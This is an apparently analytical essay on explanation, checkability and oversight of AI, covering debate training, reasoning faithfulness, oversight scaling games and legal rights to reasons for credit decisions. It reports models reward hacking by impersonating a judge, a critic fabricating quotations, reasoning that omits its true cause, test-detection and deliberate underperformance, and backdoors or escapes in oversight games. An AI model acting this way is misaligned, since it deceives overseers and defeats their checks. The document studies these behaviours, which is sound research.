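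These models are tiny by current standards, but larger ones behave similarly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

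Adding a critic, played by the same model and rewarded whenever the judge rejected the solution, mostly prevented this. The judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Preventing the collapse in accuracy matters more than the size of the gain, because on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training before accuracy fell.

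This is the most important change since Wen and colleagues' experiment, because it suggests that training on approval doesn't have to end in persuasion. But without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them, and they limited critiques to 150 words. That limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

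The critic didn't become honest either. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it more for attacking them, and by the end it rarely conceded. With a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations and attributed them to the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Accuracy improved, but a person who read these exchanges as explanations would learn some false things.

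### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

When people can't judge an answer, checking the reasoning that a model writes before it may not be enough. Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that models' written reasoning could omit what had driven the answer. A reader who checked every stated step would then miss the real reason.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes how researchers detect such omissions by looking for inconsistencies. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and support it with different reasoning each time. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

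*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work that supports that improvement, although one of the comparisons tested only hints about what the user believed. It also reports that a model's private draft may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. Researchers now distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is whether an overseer can use the reasoning to notice what matters. A model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor if everything it writes is true but it leaves out a key factor. Monitorability varies sharply between model families, so an overseer can't assume that a method that worked on one will work on another.

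Better reasoning traces help overseers catch a model that writes down its plan to cheat, but they are much weaker evidence that a model isn't cheating. This is another case of one-sided checkability, because a model can plan to cheat without writing anything suspicious. Developers who train a model to write reasoning that overseers like may remove the suspicious sentences without removing the tendency to cheat.

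### As the gap grows

These methods are meant for AI that is more capable than its overseers, so their results matter most where the gap is large. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the gap with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 in 11. The researchers had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They then estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher for general ability.

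| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge choosing between two sides at random would be right half the time. The estimates also include help from a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain works only if every step does, so if each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 59% of the time. Success rates fall further for stronger systems.

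The effect of greater ability differed between the games. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better. Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and the backdoors were simpler than real attacks, so the exact rates are out of date, but the differences between the games are more likely to last.

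An AI judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may matter more than the gap in capability between it and the model it judges. In two comparisons Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its solver was fooled sooner. How deeply a judge was fooled correlated with how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's initial ability, and almost all of the judges were at least as strong as the model they judged. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* finds that AI judges miss more on problems they couldn't solve themselves, which is where people would most want their help.

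To measure an overseer's catch rate, someone has to know which answers are wrong. Researchers meet this requirement by "sandwiching", in which non-experts answer questions with AI help and experts who already know the answers grade them. Carro and colleagues' experiment was similar, since the researchers knew which statements were true. The approach stops working when even the experts can't check a model's output. People then have to extrapolate from easier questions, and a model trained on approval could do well on those because its mistakes there would show.

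## What are explanations for, besides checking?

A bank that refuses a mortgage because the applicant earns too little can check its decision in a minute by comparing two numbers, but it still has to tell the applicant why. People want explanations for several purposes that would remain even if checking took no effort. Such a purpose limits the proposal if it changes what has to come with an easily checked output. If someone can serve the purpose at another time, or without explaining each output, it only adds a separate duty.

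### Contesting a decision

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific reasons. In Debevoise's example, a letter tells a mortgage applicant that their debts are high for their income, that the property is worth too little as security, and that two delinquent accounts have lowered their credit score. The applicant can then dispute a wrong entry, appeal, or fix the problem before applying again. The lender doesn't have to say how it weighed every factor.

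In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that this duty applies equally to black-box algorithms. It later withdrew that guidance (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026, *The Open-Box Fallacy*), but the duty itself comes from the Act and its regulations.

Part of this duty is about checking. If one of the delinquent accounts belongs to somebody else, the bank would have to investigate to find out, whereas the applicant knows as soon as they read the letter. A short list of reasons therefore lets the person who can check most easily do the checking.

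People have an interest in knowing why they were refused a loan even when the refusal is correct. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that someone can accept all the facts and still object to the reasoning, but only if they know what it was. People also need to know how such decisions work to plan their lives. One reply is that a lender could instead publish the system's goals, data, error rates and biases. Buijsman accepts that this would help people argue about the system as a whole, but it wouldn't help them contest a single decision.

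The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 on what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

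The words "actually applied" matter because a false account of a refusal can lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing, whereas a false account of how a model added two numbers can still help a reader check the sum. One common method carries this risk. It explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single applicant. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

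Suppose a model multiplies an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, by their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 200. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and four years in the job scores 160. Near that point, an extra $1,000 adds 4 points and an extra year adds 40. A simple model with those weights correctly predicts that another $10,000 would be enough. But it predicts a score of 280 if the applicant moves to a job that pays $100,000 and stays for a year, while the real model would give them 100 and refuse them again.

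The lender can avoid this problem by rerunning the real model with different inputs. "You would have been approved with an income of $50,000" is then true whatever happens inside the model, so the applicant doesn't need an explanation of how the model works. But the statement doesn't show that multiplying income by years is a sensible way to judge borrowers, which the applicant may also want to contest.

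The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a related right for decisions based on high-risk AI systems, in fields such as credit and hiring. People can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give this right, so it should matter most when a person makes the final decision with an AI's help.

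The amended EU AI Act leaves it unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the Act was due to apply. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not postponed. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't cover credit and hiring until 2 December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. A lender could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

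People need to be able to contest decisions, and this limits the proposal. When an AI output leads to a decision against someone, that person should get the true main reasons for it, no matter how easily the decision-maker can check it. This minimum doesn't require a deep explanation.

The requirement also leaves room for opaque AI. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI approves the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Every refusal then comes with a person's reasons, and claimants don't need to contest an approval. The employees aren't fully independent of the AI, though, because they know the claims they receive failed its screening and may be more suspicious of them.

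### Improving a system and predicting its failures

Developers want to know why a system made a mistake so that they can fix it and find similar ones. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The cause is easy to guess in this case, and a developer who knows it can test the software on other round, orange objects before they lead to similar mistakes.

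Most errors are subtler, and an explanation may not lead to a fix. Buijsman admits that hoping for targeted fixes may be wishful thinking, because developers can do little to a neural network except retrain it, and changing its internal parameters often has side effects. Konrad and colleagues cite tests in which prompting and further training steered models better than sparse autoencoders, which are used to find interpretable features inside a network.

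Predicting failures is difficult because an AI can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar. In a field experiment that Konrad and colleagues describe, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem. Buijsman adds that a short training session on using the AI made answers to business problems worse. Their quality fell by 29% among consultants who had the training and by 16% among those who used the AI without it.

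A good account of the AI's weaknesses might have warned them, but the usual explanations don't provide one. In studies that Buijsman reviews, people who saw which factors had influenced a model were no better at predicting what it would do with new inputs.

Testing can replace some of this explanation. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers have found biases in unexplainable AI. They can do this by comparing its outputs for different groups of people, although such tests find only the biases someone thinks to look for.

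Improving a system is a separate duty that falls mainly on the developer. A driver doesn't need an explanation every time the car recognises a traffic light, but the developer needs a record of the camera's input and the software's actions, because failures are hard to diagnose without one.

### Aims and shortcuts that correct answers hide

A model can give correct answers for reasons that will later cause trouble. In the shortcut described earlier, for example, a medical model treats a doctor's decision to order a test as a sign of danger. A hidden aim could do more damage. A model that behaves well only when it expects people to check its work would look reliable in every test.

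Models have some of the abilities this would take. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study that tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Other researchers have prompted or trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities.

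Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, but argue that understanding a model doesn't bring control over it. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour.

That reply seems weak, because someone who discovers a hidden aim can stop using the model instead of correcting it. If anything, the study supports looking inside models, since the internal representations contained warnings that the outputs did not reflect.

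How much a model's hidden aims matter for the proposal depends on how complete the check is. A graph colouring can be checked completely, so people can accept a valid one without knowing the aims of the program that produced it. Most checks are less complete, and a model that wanted to cause harm would put its errors where people rarely look.

Suppose that 1% of an AI's code changes contain an ordinary bug that would cost $10,000, and that review catches 90% of these bugs. The missed bugs cost an average of $10 per change. Suppose also that 0.1% of changes contain a deliberate flaw that would cost $1 million, and that review catches only 10% of these flaws. The missed flaws add an average of $900 per change, even though deliberate flaws are ten times rarer than ordinary bugs.

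Anyone using the proposal therefore has to judge how easy an output would be to check if the model were trying to get past the check. Hidden aims limit the proposal where an output is easy to check only if the model is honest. A longer explanation from the same model wouldn't help much, because the model could leave the flaw out of it. The evidence has to come from people who can examine the model itself, which they can do once for each version rather than for every output.

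### Understanding

A machine-checked proof can show that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand the mathematics better. A person can also check a proof without grasping its idea, as Fortnow did with Håstad's. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

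Understanding also has practical value, since a mathematician who knows why a proof works may be able to use the idea on another problem.

However, the explanation doesn't have to arrive with the answer or come from the AI. Tao worked out much of why the Jacobian counterexample works after Fable had found it. A school that uses a graph colouring to schedule exams may never need to understand how the software found the colouring.

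Making a proof understandable is therefore a separate duty from checking it, and it isn't obvious who is responsible for it. If AI produces proofs faster than mathematicians can understand them, volunteers like Tao won't keep up. So a journal could reasonably ask for a readable account of a machine-checked proof, even though its referees wouldn't need one to accept the theorem.

### How societies authorise experts they can't see into

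Konrad and colleagues argue against making an account of a model's internals the main condition for using it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think. They rely on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability, and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues would treat AI similarly and authorise particular uses, not whole models. Each use would need six properties:

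1. It stays within a stated domain.
2. Someone independent can check the outputs.
3. Someone monitors it after release.
4. A named party is accountable for it.
5. The people it affects can get reasons and appeal.
6. There are rules, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing it.

Each property scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 otherwise, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A system with five of the six properties therefore fails, although its average would be 83%. Even under this scheme, the fifth property preserves the right to reasons.

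Konrad and colleagues also rate how well existing rules and practices provide these properties, as low, medium or high.

| Field | Rated high | Rated low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Domain, checking, accountability | Monitoring |
| Credit | Domain, accountability, appeal | Monitoring |
| Employment | Domain | Withdrawal |
| Autonomous vehicles and infrastructure | Monitoring | Appeal |
| Criminal justice | Accountability | Checking, monitoring, appeal, withdrawal |

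Every field has at least one low rating. If "low" counts as zero, the minimum rule would not authorise AI in any of them. In medicine, a review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study for monitoring after release. Konrad and colleagues say such a gap would block authorisation under their rule. That may be a good standard, but it is stricter than the one societies apply, so the comparison with surgeons can't justify it alone.

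The comparison has other limits. A surgeon can answer questions, and a court that hears a malpractice claim will want reasons. One surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients, while a model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* makes a narrower case, defending at least the lower-risk uses of medical AI that nobody can explain, provided that the AI passes rigorous performance tests and public bodies review it. It responds to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that unexplainable AI can't meet the standards of public justification that a liberal democracy requires. If the public is owed reasons for allowing a tool, a regulator can give them without knowing how the tool works inside.

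The strongest argument for opaque medical AI is that it may help more patients. If an opaque tool finds 90 of 100 cancers and an explainable one finds 85, choosing the explainable tool leaves five more people undiagnosed. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) likewise want regulators to put more weight on validation, meaning tests before and after release of whether a system's outputs are reliable. They would still require explanations where the benefits are large and the cost is reasonable.

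Buijsman objects that an AI's accuracy doesn't show how well people will do with it. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they usually kept their own answer. In another experiment, 181 recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. These results are a reason to measure the quality of the final decisions as well as the AI's error rate. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, its opacity is no objection to it as far as outcomes are concerned.

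The defence of opaque experts is mostly consistent with the proposal, which also relies on a system record when no explanation makes an output checkable. The two differ more when nobody has a plausible way to check the outputs. In that case, Konrad and colleagues would allow the AI only to support a named, accountable person. Accountability gives that person a reason to be careful but no way to tell whether the AI is right.

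### Asking for a justification instead

Babic and colleagues would demand a justification instead of an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, John gives blood because he wants to find out whether he has an infection. That reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting patients at risk.

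Babic and colleagues apply the distinction to an algorithm that ranks 100 people waiting for a kidney. Tom, in 57th place, would learn little about whether his place is fair from a list of the inputs that put him there. A justification would discuss how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he would live afterwards compared with other patients. It might also rule out any use of race. In an extreme version, white patients in their fifties and in poor health fill the first 50 places, while Tom and the other healthy young Black patients fill the rest. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, however the algorithm arrived at it.

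They think a justification is especially important when a decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. For less sensitive decisions, people could request one, and nobody should expect one for each trade by a high-speed trading system. They also think humans should write the justifications, because facts alone can't determine which values to apply.

This fills a gap in the proposal. A doctor can check that the algorithm gave each expected year of life the stated weight, but no check of the calculation can show that the weight is fair. Similarly, the expert in *Jackson* couldn't justify the weights in his patent scores. Defending the weights is mostly a separate duty, because the people who run the queue can do it once for everyone in it.

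A justification can't replace the true reasons, however. Babic and colleagues imagine an otherwise fair organ-allocation algorithm that disadvantages patients who drive red sports cars. They use the example to show that transparency doesn't guarantee trust, but it also shows that a justification can leave out a true reason. If nobody knew about the rule, the hospital could defend Tom's place by citing his health, and he would never learn that his car had counted against him. An audit could find the rule, but only if somebody thought to compare the patients' cars.
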